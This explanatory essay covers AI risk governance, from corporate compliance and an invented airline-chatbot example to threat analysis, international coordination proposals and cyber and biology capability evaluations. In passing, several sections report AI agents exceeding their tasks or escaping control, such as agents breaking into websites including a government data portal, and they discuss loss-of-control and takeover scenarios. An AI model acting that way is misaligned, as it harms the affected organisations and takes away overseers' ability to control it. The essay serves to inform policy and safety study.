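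The certificate covers how a company manages AI and is weak evidence of how well a particular model performs. Two certified companies could run chatbots with error rates of 1 and 5 per cent, provided each had assessed the risk, decided how much to tolerate and kept within that limit. The standard also predates most of the agents that companies now use. In a keynote for an American National Standards Institute summit, Schlenoff, a robotics-standards specialist, listed two companion standards from 2025 but noted that no consensus standards yet existed for agents.

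Directors of American companies are legally required to have some system of oversight. The leading decisions come from Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated. In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware judge concluded that directors must try in good faith to set up a reporting system that brings possible violations of law to their attention. Under later decisions, directors breach this duty if they never try to create such a system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings.

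In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued after contaminated products from Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let the lawsuit proceed because, on the facts alleged, the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it, even though hardly any risk matters more to a company that sells only ice cream. A court might reason similarly about the board of an AI developer that never discussed whether its models were safe.

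But directors lose such cases only if they acted in bad faith. A board that sets up a mediocre system and considers its reports in good faith will usually win, and the *Caremark* judge called this possibly the hardest claim in corporate law to prove. Directors owe the duty to the company and its shareholders, so any damages normally go to the company, not to the people harmed by the ice cream. Courts have also been reluctant to punish directors for taking lawful business risks that turned out badly, so if releasing a dangerous model broke no law, a shareholder might struggle to win even after a disaster.

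### A worked example: an airline's chatbot

Suppose an airline adds a generative model to its website to answer questions about fares, refunds and baggage. This airline and its figures below are invented, but a similar case involved Air Canada. Its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

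The airline first enters the risk of false answers in its risk register, a table that lists each risk, its likely cost, who is responsible for it and what the company will do about it. The head of customer service is responsible for this risk. She expects customers to ask 100,000 questions a month. Her staff put 2,000 sample questions to the model and compare its replies with the airline's rules, the kind of check against known answers that NIST recommends. The model gets 80 wrong, or 4 per cent.

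At that rate, customers would receive 4,000 false answers a month. If one in ten of those customers acts on the answer and loses $60, the harm is 400 × $60, or $24,000 a month. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft guide for NIST, recommends using registers like this one to build a risk profile of the whole enterprise. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), executives can then compare technical risks with other kinds by their effects on money, mission and reputation. The airline's board can weigh the $24,000 a month against, say, the cost of lost luggage.

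The airline adds three controls. The model must answer from the current rules and show the relevant passage. Refund claims above $500 go to staff. All questions about allergies and medical equipment also go to staff, because a wrong answer could cause physical harm that a refund would not undo.

The airline also sets a threshold for launch, as NIST suggests for any such decision. It must be confident that fewer than 1 per cent of answers are false. With the controls in place, the model gets 14 of 2,000 questions wrong, or 0.7 per cent, but with a sample of this size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.2 per cent. The head of customer service therefore delays the launch and orders a bigger test. The rate is again 0.7 per cent, but with 10,000 questions the plausible range narrows to between 0.5 and 0.9 per cent, so the airline launches the chatbot.

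| Stage | Questions checked | False answers | Rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before controls | 2,000 | 80 | 4.0% | Add controls |
| After controls | 2,000 | 14 | 0.7% | Delay; the sample is too small |
| Larger test | 10,000 | 70 | 0.7% | Launch |
| Third month of use | 3,000 | 54 | 1.8% | Report an incident and repair |
| Fourth month of use | 3,000 | 18 | 0.6% | Continue |

At an error rate of 0.7 per cent, the chatbot still gives 700 false answers a month, and about 70 customers lose a total of $4,200. The airline accepts this remaining risk and pays them back.

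Staff check a random 3,000 answers every month. In the third month they find 54 errors, or 1.8 per cent, mostly about cabin bags. The airline had changed its baggage allowance, but the chatbot was still using the old one. An employee files an incident report that gives the system's name, the date, what happened and who was harmed, which are among the details NIST thinks such a report needs. Human staff answer baggage questions in the meantime. NIST advises companies to test this sort of manual fallback in advance, which matters here because the call centre suddenly has a lot more work.

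The airline uses the chat logs to identify the affected customers. The error rate was 1.1 percentage points above normal, so the chatbot gave about 1,100 extra false answers that month. On the earlier assumption, 110 of those customers lost $60 each, and the airline refunds $6,600. It then finds that the team that sets baggage rules had no procedure for telling the team that runs the chatbot about changes. From now on, nobody can publish a new rule without updating the chatbot's documents, and the test includes more baggage questions. The next month, the error rate is 0.6 per cent.

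### Why this risk is easy to control

The airline can control false answers because they are common. In a normal month, staff find about 21 errors in their sample, which is enough to notice when the number more than doubles. If the model also gave an extremely dangerous answer once in every million questions, it would give one about every ten months at 100,000 questions a month. Staff who check 3 per cent of answers would find one about every 28 years.

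Testing before launch can't rule out rare failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3, so after n clean tests a company can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that the dangerous answer occurs less than once in a million questions, the airline would need about 3 million tests without a failure. This result holds only if customers ask the same sort of questions as the testers, and an attacker would look for questions that the testers missed. After launch, software can scan every conversation instead of 3 per cent of them, which helps if somebody knows in advance what to look for.

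The airline can also tell which answers are right, because it wrote the baggage rules. It knows which customers received wrong answers, and it can fully compensate each of them with $60.

Companies have no settled standard for checking outputs for copyright infringement because, as NIST noted in 2024, the legal status of much generated content was still in dispute. Bias is hard to detect from individual complaints. A customer who gets worse service because of her dialect sees only her own conversation, so she may have nothing specific to complain about. The company has to compare groups of customers, which requires information about them that it may not have or want to collect. Compliance programmes can still reduce both risks, though with more effort and less certainty about the result.

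If the airline let the model issue refunds and rebook flights on its own, the same 0.7 per cent error rate would mean 700 wrong actions a month, some hard to undo once a plane has left. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a NIST workshop with more than 400 participants, some of whom warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. NIST plans to update its guidance on responding to computer incidents, partly because a technically secure system can still do harm through wrong answers or unintended actions. It also plans voluntary principles for incidents in which highly capable agents go beyond their assigned task during training or evaluation. A developer that followed them would report, investigate and correct small losses of control, as the airline would with its model's errors.

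### What the largest companies acknowledge

Real companies may not behave as well as the airline. The broadest evidence comes from a study of 200 listed companies by Saeri and colleagues at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. The sample included the world's 100 largest by market value in December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. The researchers collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, and looked for statements in which a company recognised any of 24 AI risks. A language model classified the relevant passages, and people then reviewed the classification for every company and risk.

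The resulting percentages measure how many companies publicly acknowledge each risk. For leaks of personal data by AI, they include companies that state the risk but do nothing about it, and omit companies that prevent leaks without publicly mentioning the risk.

Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk at all. For the largest 1,000, the researchers estimate 62 per cent, with a margin of 8 points either way. Each randomly drawn company stands for nine in that estimate, so smaller companies dominate it. These were the results for some of the risks among the top 100:

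| Risk | Companies acknowledging it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% |
| False information | 16% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% |
| AI misalignment (systems acting against human goals) | 2% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing at the expense of safety) | 0% |

The weapons and cyberattacks category ranges from cheaper malware to nuclear weapons, so a company worried only about hackers would count towards the 35 per cent. The figure doesn't necessarily reflect widespread concern about mass casualties.

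Saeri and colleagues compared these figures with the judgements of 272 AI experts they had surveyed separately. They found no correlation between how severe the experts considered a risk and how many companies acknowledged it. Companies tended to mention the risks to which their own industry was more vulnerable. But where the experts judged an industry extremely vulnerable to a risk, companies in that industry did not acknowledge it in 77 per cent of cases.

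Not every omission is negligent. A food manufacturer that doesn't discuss AI misalignment may be right to leave it to others, and the researchers don't think every company should report on every risk. If ordinary companies can't control the largest dangers, we would expect them to say little about those dangers.

Developers of general-purpose models don't have that excuse. Of the 13 in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination and only 2 acknowledged misalignment. The finding is weaker than it looks because the sample covered only companies listed on a stock exchange, which left out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The researchers also excluded documents about individual models, where a developer might well discuss misalignment.

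The experts put false information among the five most severe risks, along with weapons and dangerous capabilities. The airline easily controlled this type of failure in its own baggage answers, but it can't correct the combined effect on people's beliefs of millions of false statements from thousands of systems. A programme that works well for each company may still leave much of the problem unsolved for society as a whole.

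### How programmes fail, and whether they are only paperwork

In *Navigating AI Compliance* (2024), the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, looked for lessons about AI in other industries' compliance failures, which it sorted into institutional, procedural and performance failures. An institutional failure starts with executives who don't care about compliance or don't give anybody the authority to enforce it. In a procedural failure, the company has a sensible policy but its procedures and training don't match it. A performance failure occurs when an employee doesn't follow the procedure or an automated system doesn't work as intended.

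The airline's baggage error was procedural, because everybody agreed that the chatbot should give correct answers but nobody had the job of updating it. The remedy was cheap. If the chief executive had instead ordered the launch after the first test because a competitor already had a chatbot, better procedures would not have helped, since he could have overruled those too. That failure would have been institutional, like the one alleged at Blue Bell. If a tired reviewer had marked wrong answers as right, the airline would have needed a second reviewer or a shorter shift.

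Critics object that compliance programmes produce paperwork more reliably than safety, and some evidence supports them. Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported taking some measure against AI risks but rarely explained which measure addressed which risk. The researchers also examined the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary international scheme for reporting on AI, and concluded that even under its 2026 version, a company could describe its risk management without naming any risk it faces. They cite research on environmental reporting that found companies sometimes publish more instead of changing what they do.

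But records can change behaviour when somebody uses them. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8 per cent relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe, according to a 2021 study cited by Saeri and colleagues. At the airline, the written threshold gave the head of customer service a reason to delay the launch even though the result looked good enough, and she used the logs to find the people who were owed money.

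To tell whether a compliance programme works or exists only on paper, an outsider could ask whether it has ever stopped or delayed anything, and whether the error rate fell afterwards. Saeri and colleagues could not answer these questions from public documents, so their results don't show how well the programmes work. The airline could easily answer them from its monthly samples. A developer could show that its safeguards against biological weapons had delayed a release, but it would have no monthly count of attacks to show that the safeguards had worked.

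## What does a national-security threat analysis add, and why make it multinational?

Security agencies also have to prepare for attacks that are too rare to count, and they use threat analysis to do so. The Federation of American Scientists adapted this method to AI in its 2026 briefing, a companion to a longer report with the Future of Life Institute.

### An attack on hospitals, step by step

Suppose a criminal group in one country uses a generative model to prepare attacks on hospitals in three others. It plans to disable the hospitals' computers and demand money to restore them.

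The analyst starts with the threat, a group that wants a ransom and so will probably choose hospitals that can pay and can't wait. Last year the group had one skilled programmer and could attack one hospital. The Federation points out that AI tools can speed up the work, from scouting a target to writing code that exploits a flaw. They also reduce the expertise required. The analyst therefore asks what the group can do now that it couldn't do then. If the group were a front for a hostile intelligence service, its purpose might be to cause panic, and paying the ransom would achieve nothing.

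The next step is to assess the hospitals' vulnerabilities, which may include outdated software and staff who would trust a convincing fake email. Other weaknesses are institutional. If several hospitals buy their records system from one supplier, a single flaw exposes them all. If nobody on the night shift has the authority to disconnect the network, the attack spreads until morning.

The last step is to assess the consequences. A hospital without computers can normally send emergency patients to another one nearby, but not if the attackers have disabled that hospital's computers too. Governments may also misread what has happened, and one of the three countries might blame a hostile neighbour and retaliate.

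The Federation doesn't specify how threat, vulnerability and consequence combine, but the simplest version multiplies them. With invented figures, the model's effect might look like this:

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 1 | 6 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 20% | 30% |
| Harm from each success | $10 million | $15 million |
| Expected harm per year | $2 million | $27 million |

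The number of attacks rises sixfold and the other two figures rise by half, so the expected harm is 13.5 times as large. A developer that tested only the model's skill at breaking into a network would see the success rate rise from 20 to 30 per cent, and could reasonably call that modest. It would miss that the group can now attack six hospitals instead of one, sometimes two in the same city.

Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for the largest risks. The Federation concedes that evidence is limited and that existing tests often fail to show how a system will perform against an adversary. It wants governments to watch a few early indicators, such as how long AI systems can work unaided, and to tie them to decisions. For instance, a health ministry could commit to paying for offline backups once a model completes an entire attack in a test. The briefing also suggests asking anyone who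 proposes a policy what evidence would change their mind and whether it will arrive in time. Evidence about attacks on hospitals probably will, because criminals attack them often, but evidence about a loss of control that ends in extinction may not.

The analyst's general view of AI also affects the result. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype would call the right-hand column exaggerated. Someone who regards it as a powerful but normal technology would expect better defences to spread over a couple of decades. Someone who expects superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly everything, would worry more about an attack that no human directs. Threat analysis can make these assumptions explicit, but it can't show which is right.

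### What the developer's risk register would miss

The model's developer probably lists cybercrime in its risk register, with filters, a rule for closing accounts and a manager responsible for both. But it probably doesn't know this group exists, even if the police in one country have an informant who has heard the group discuss hospitals.

Secrecy limits testing too. To judge whether a model's plan for an attack would work, testers may need to compare it with software flaws that a government knows about and hasn't disclosed. The problem is worse for nuclear weapons, because many of the correct answers are state secrets that a developer can't lawfully hold, even to check its model's responses.

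A single developer also sees only its own customers. Suppose every developer investigates when it finds ten linked accounts being used to ask suspicious questions. The group opens 24 accounts, six with each of four developers, and nobody investigates. An organisation that received reports from all four would notice the pattern, but only if the developers reported accounts that fell below their own thresholds. Some of those accounts would belong to innocent people, such as security consultants paid by hospitals to look for flaws.

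Even if a developer identified the group, it could do little more than close the group's accounts. Governments can seize the group's servers through the courts, order their own cyber forces to disrupt the operation, or ask the host country to arrest the members.

But governments also need the developer, because without its logs an analyst could only guess how much the model had helped. Ordinary compliance work is still the hospitals' main protection, since patched systems and tested backups help no matter who the attacker is.

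### What the United Kingdom and the United States have set up

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both renamed since they were founded, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, in some cases before release. In November 2024 the US body formed an interagency taskforce on AI and national security, with members from the defence, energy and homeland security departments. The taskforce lets civilian testers draw on classified knowledge. The Federation wants CAISI to take on more, including much of the work on incident reporting and the security of the most capable models.

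A US order of June 2026 provides for government review of frontier models before release, but developers take part voluntarily. In the hospital case, reviewers could warn health services about a new model's abilities before criminals had access to it. However, a developer that expects a bad result can decline review, and its model is the one reviewers most need to see. This matters especially for open-weight models, because their release cannot be undone.

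On 4 October President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. It has 120 days to make recommendations, until around the start of February 2027. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force will consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies. At its first meeting it asked the president's science advisers to examine cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

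Under the charter described in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force would also examine whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Such a rule might have let the government see all 24 of the group's accounts. Clayton's example, in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), is much milder. During tests between May and August, agents built by Anthropic submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website. Clayton said the government immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and prevent a recurrence. He also rejected the idea that an agent's autonomy excuses its developer, saying, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

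An intelligence chief runs the force, but much of this work is compliance. Clayton has pointed to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve, which supervise financial markets and banks, as sources of risk-management models. The force's authority is uncertain. The Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan objected that the force lacked a durable strategy with congressional authorisation.

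Novak reports in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* that the Justice Department set up a separate task force in November to stop foreign actors and fraudsters from misusing American AI. Its work could cover the hospital group, but prosecutors would still need the host country's help to arrest anyone.

### Why one state is not enough

In the example, the group makes two attacks a year in each of the three countries, and each country can expect $9 million of harm. Suppose one country improves its hospitals' defences so that only 10 per cent of attacks there succeed. If the group carried on as before, the total would fall from $27 million to $21 million. But the group moves its two attacks from that country to the neighbours, one to each. The well-defended country loses nothing, its neighbours lose $13.5 million each, and the total is still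 $27 million.

Breaking up the group would protect everyone. If doing so cost $12 million, no country would pay that alone to save $9 million, but three countries could split the cost at $4 million each. This is a good reason to cooperate, though not necessarily through intelligence agencies, since police forces already run joint operations against cybercriminals.

Three countries may be enough to stop one gang, but keeping a dangerous model from every gang requires everyone who could publish one to cooperate. Suppose 20 developers in several countries could build such a model, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of withholding the weights. The chance that all 20 do so is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. Economists call this a weakest-link problem because the least careful participant determines the result.

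The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) similarly argues that individual countries struggle to impose effective constraints on AI, yet none can escape its effects. It also blames export controls for making countries less willing to cooperate. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and the report's contributors include Alibaba Cloud and Tencent as well as European academics. Chinese companies have an obvious interest in the argument about export controls, but the United States and China are competing over AI. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after the trip the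 treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

Many countries would have little information to share even if they wanted to. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses. The assessment used public information and left out military AI, so it would not have detected secret exchanges between intelligence agencies.

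Proposals for a multinational regime have very different aims, and the more ambitious ones require much more inspection:

| Aim | What countries would have to verify | Why a rival might take part |
|---|---|---|
| Share tests and warn each other of incidents | Whether a warning is honest | To avoid a war over an accident |
| Deter bids for dominance and keep dangerous AI from terrorists | Where the chips are and what rivals are building | For fear that the other side will win |
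| Prohibit superintelligence | That nobody is building it | For fear that even the winner would lose everything |

### Shared tests and incident warnings

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States helped to found, brings government bodies together to test frontier models jointly. They can check, for example, whether a model that refuses a request in English complies with it in Japanese. Countries don't have to trust one another much to do this, because each can repeat the others' tests on any model to which it has access. Jointly testing developers' most sensitive models requires more trust, because a government may not want a rival's experts to have access to them.

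China and the United States are trying something more modest. On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan and kept chip controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Trump and Xi then met in Washington. Their summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, which the White House expected to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

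The channel could be useful if AI agents cause a security breach. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche thinks it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it had not attacked deliberately if agents broke into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure.

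A telephone call wouldn't prove that the attack was an accident, because a government that had ordered it would make the same claim. To be believed, the caller would have to provide something an attacker would be reluctant to give, such as the agents' logs or proof that the developer had shut the agents down. But logs can reveal how capable a model is and how its developer built it. Each side therefore has a strong incentive to report an intrusion the other will discover anyway, but much less incentive to report an escape it has contained at home.

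The two governments also have to decide what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment-fund founder quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer the call. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an outlet linked to Chinese state television, lists more questions: which kinds of model behaviour are a serious loss of control, how soon a government must report one, what it must disclose, and what happens if it stays silent. As with an airline's incident reports on its chatbot, the purpose is to learn from past cases, and the commentary adds that without reports there will be no record from which to learn how the risks develop.

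In November Bessent said he also expected the countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release (quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed a session for the 27th. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described the meeting as due that month and urged the governments to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. These reports show that the governments had scheduled a meeting, but not that it took place or settled any of the definitions.

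The leaders' statements give mixed evidence of how far they would go to control AI. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the two presidents had agreed never to let AI launch a major military action by itself, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Trump said both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but he has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

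### Deterrence and non-proliferation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivalry to continue and try to make it safer. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence project because the rival may dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and puts everyone in danger if it doesn't. Threatened states would therefore sabotage the project, by cyberattack or by physically damaging its data centres, and the prospect of this should discourage anyone from starting. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

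A threat to stop a rival's AI project can work only if the state making it can detect the project in time and stop it. The rival must also believe the threat, and both states must understand what would trigger it. Detection is difficult because a bid for dominance and a commercial training run may use the same chips in the same building.

Suppose a state would lose 1,000 units if its rival achieved permanent dominance, and 50 from the retaliation if it sabotaged the rival's data centre. If sabotage always works, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the rival is really bidding for dominance exceeds 50/1,000, or 5 per cent. At that threshold, 19 out of 20 attacks would hit a project that was not a bid for dominance. A greater fear of losing makes a state's threat more credible, but it also reduces the evidence the state needs before it attacks.

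Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that the arrangement would need care. They want states to communicate in advance how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities, and allow some transparency into what happens inside them. They classify preparing the cyberattacks as a well-defined technical task, but the arrangement's stability depends on agreeing on thresholds and watching rival projects. They count these among the "wicked" problems, which are open-ended and where each attempted solution can create new difficulties.

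Deterrence would do nothing about the hospital group, which isn't seeking world dominance. For terrorists and other rogue actors, the same strategy recommends non-proliferation. States would track advanced chips and stop smugglers, while developers would protect their models' weights from theft and detect and block malicious customers. Powerful states have more reason to cooperate on this than on limiting themselves, since all of them are potential victims. But a government may tolerate criminals who attack only foreigners.

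These measures would help the hospitals if the group needed a model whose weights were still secret, but they would come too late if an open-weight model it had already downloaded was good enough. Knowing where a chip is also may not reveal who is using it, which is why the American rules of November restrict Chinese organisations from renting computing power in data centres abroad.

### Prohibition by treaty

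The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wants a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. Its researchers think that one built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the computing power used in training, verify compliance by tracking chips and checking their use, and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence.

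Large data centres are hard to hide, but limits on computing power become less effective as algorithms improve. Suppose a treaty restricts every project that needs 10,000 chips, and researchers halve the computing required for the same result every year. After five years a project would need about 310 chips, and after ten years about 10. Inspectors who began by watching a few large sites would eventually have to search ordinary offices. The proposal therefore covers research as well. But researchers can begin work on a new algorithm with just a whiteboard, and monitoring everyone capable of doing so would be far more intrusive than counting chips.

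Whether states would want to comply depends on how dangerous they think superintelligence is. Let p be the probability that it destroys everyone, W a state's gain if it builds the system safely, and D its loss from destruction. A state that could build superintelligence alone would expect to benefit if (1 − p)W is greater than pD, or equivalently if p is below W/(W + D). If D is nine times W, p must be below 10 per cent for the state to expect a benefit.

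A government that puts the probability of the danger at 5 per cent would be tempted to cheat, so inspectors would have to catch it. A government that puts it at 20 per cent would prefer that nobody built the system, and would mainly need reassurance that others were complying. Without that reassurance, it might race too, because it would be exposed to the danger whoever won. People who disagree about the treaty are often disagreeing about this probability. Governments plainly don't share MIRI's estimate so far, but if they came to, much of the incentive to cheat would disappear.

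Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to a 22 November essay in which Wang found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a system 1,000 times more capable than people. But without a treaty, an American ban would bind only developers within reach of American law.

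### Where the nuclear comparison fails

All these proposals borrow from the history of nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, as a physical input that states can track and withhold. The comparison works fairly well for training the largest models, which takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and Taiwan is central to their production. It works much less well for a finished model. Missing plutonium leaves a gap in the inventory, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft, and the thief can then make many more copies.

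Inspectors can also learn something about a country's intentions from its nuclear material, since weapons normally need uranium far more enriched than most power stations use. They can't infer intentions from a chip in this way, because the same AI model might schedule a hospital's operations or help people attack the hospital. The Federation notes that governments developed nuclear weapons and relatively few actors controlled them, whereas private companies lead in AI and the technology spreads quickly. An inspectorate for AI would have to enter thousands of ordinary businesses, many with legitimate secrets to protect.

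The precedent that applies best may be the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They didn't have to trust each other or give up any weapons, and the planned US-Chinese channel requires similarly little. But the Cold War hotline connected leaders who could order their forces to stand down, whereas AI agents that had escaped human control might not obey any order from the leader who made the call.

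## Where do cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and mass persuasion fall?

Two of the most important discoveries about dangerous AI in 2026 came from the companies that built the models. Anthropic found that one of its models could exploit flaws in every major operating system, and OpenAI found that agents it was testing had broken into another company's systems. Neither company could deal with the consequences alone. Governments know more than developers about terrorists and foreign propaganda, but they see very little of developers' tests. Developers and governments therefore each control part of the risk from cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and mass persuasion, and the part each controls has changed as models have improved.

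### Cyberattack

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it didn't plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. This skill came from its general ability to write code and reason, so Anthropic probably couldn't have removed it without making the model a worse programmer. Within weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws. One was a 16-year-old flaw in a program that much other software uses to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting it.

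Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain widely used software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others. It named the arrangement Project Glasswing and offered up to $100 million of free use. The aim was to let defenders repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic also discussed the model's abilities with US officials.

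Most of this is ordinary compliance work of the kind a bank does. Anthropic tested its product before launch, found a risk it considered unacceptable, held back the general release and chose its customers carefully. But it couldn't repair other people's software. By 22 May its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic reported that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. A patch also protects only those who install it. Attackers can study a published patch to identify the flaw, so a hospital that is slow to update may be in more danger than before. In June the company extended access to about 150 more organisations after several weeks of work with its partners and the US government, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

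The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a test in which models tried to take over a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

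The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. Nobody was defending it, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers had given it access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had access to them. Those could still include many hospitals and town councils. The model failed on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial site. But it got stuck in the site's ordinary computers, so the test did not show whether it could attack the machinery.

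A month later, a newer version of the model took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, luck could easily explain the rise from three to six network takeovers. The Cooling Tower result is harder to dismiss, because no model had completed it before.

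*The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an article in the online law and security policy journal Just Security, objects that public safety depended on one company, Anthropic, choosing to restrict its Mythos model. No regulator or government had the power to stop a general release. The article accepts that Anthropic's choice was reasonable, but warns that the next developer might release a similar model widely or publish its weights. It proposes that regulators test the most capable models before deployment and have the power to pause a release if a model crosses a preset limit. It also cites reports that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, so even Anthropic's restriction may have been breached.

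Sceptics think that Anthropic exaggerated. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, they argue that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that its launch caused no catastrophe. The absence of a disaster is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it does not show whether those predictions were wrong, OpenAI's safeguards stopped attackers, or defenders repaired the most useful flaws in time. If GPT-5.5 was as capable as Mythos Preview, that also strengthens Just Security's objection, because Anthropic could keep such a capability from attackers only until a competitor offered it.

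### Biological weapons

Testers can run a whole cyberattack inside a computer, but they can measure only parts of the work behind a biological attack, using harmless substitutes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory skills that an attacker could also use.

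From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly chose 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the trial involved no dangerous pathogen. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks or told them which materials to use.

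The trial mainly measured how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have been ahead. The researchers had planned the trial expecting about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

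The participants' partial progress is more informative. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In cell culture (keeping living cells healthy and growing), 69 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

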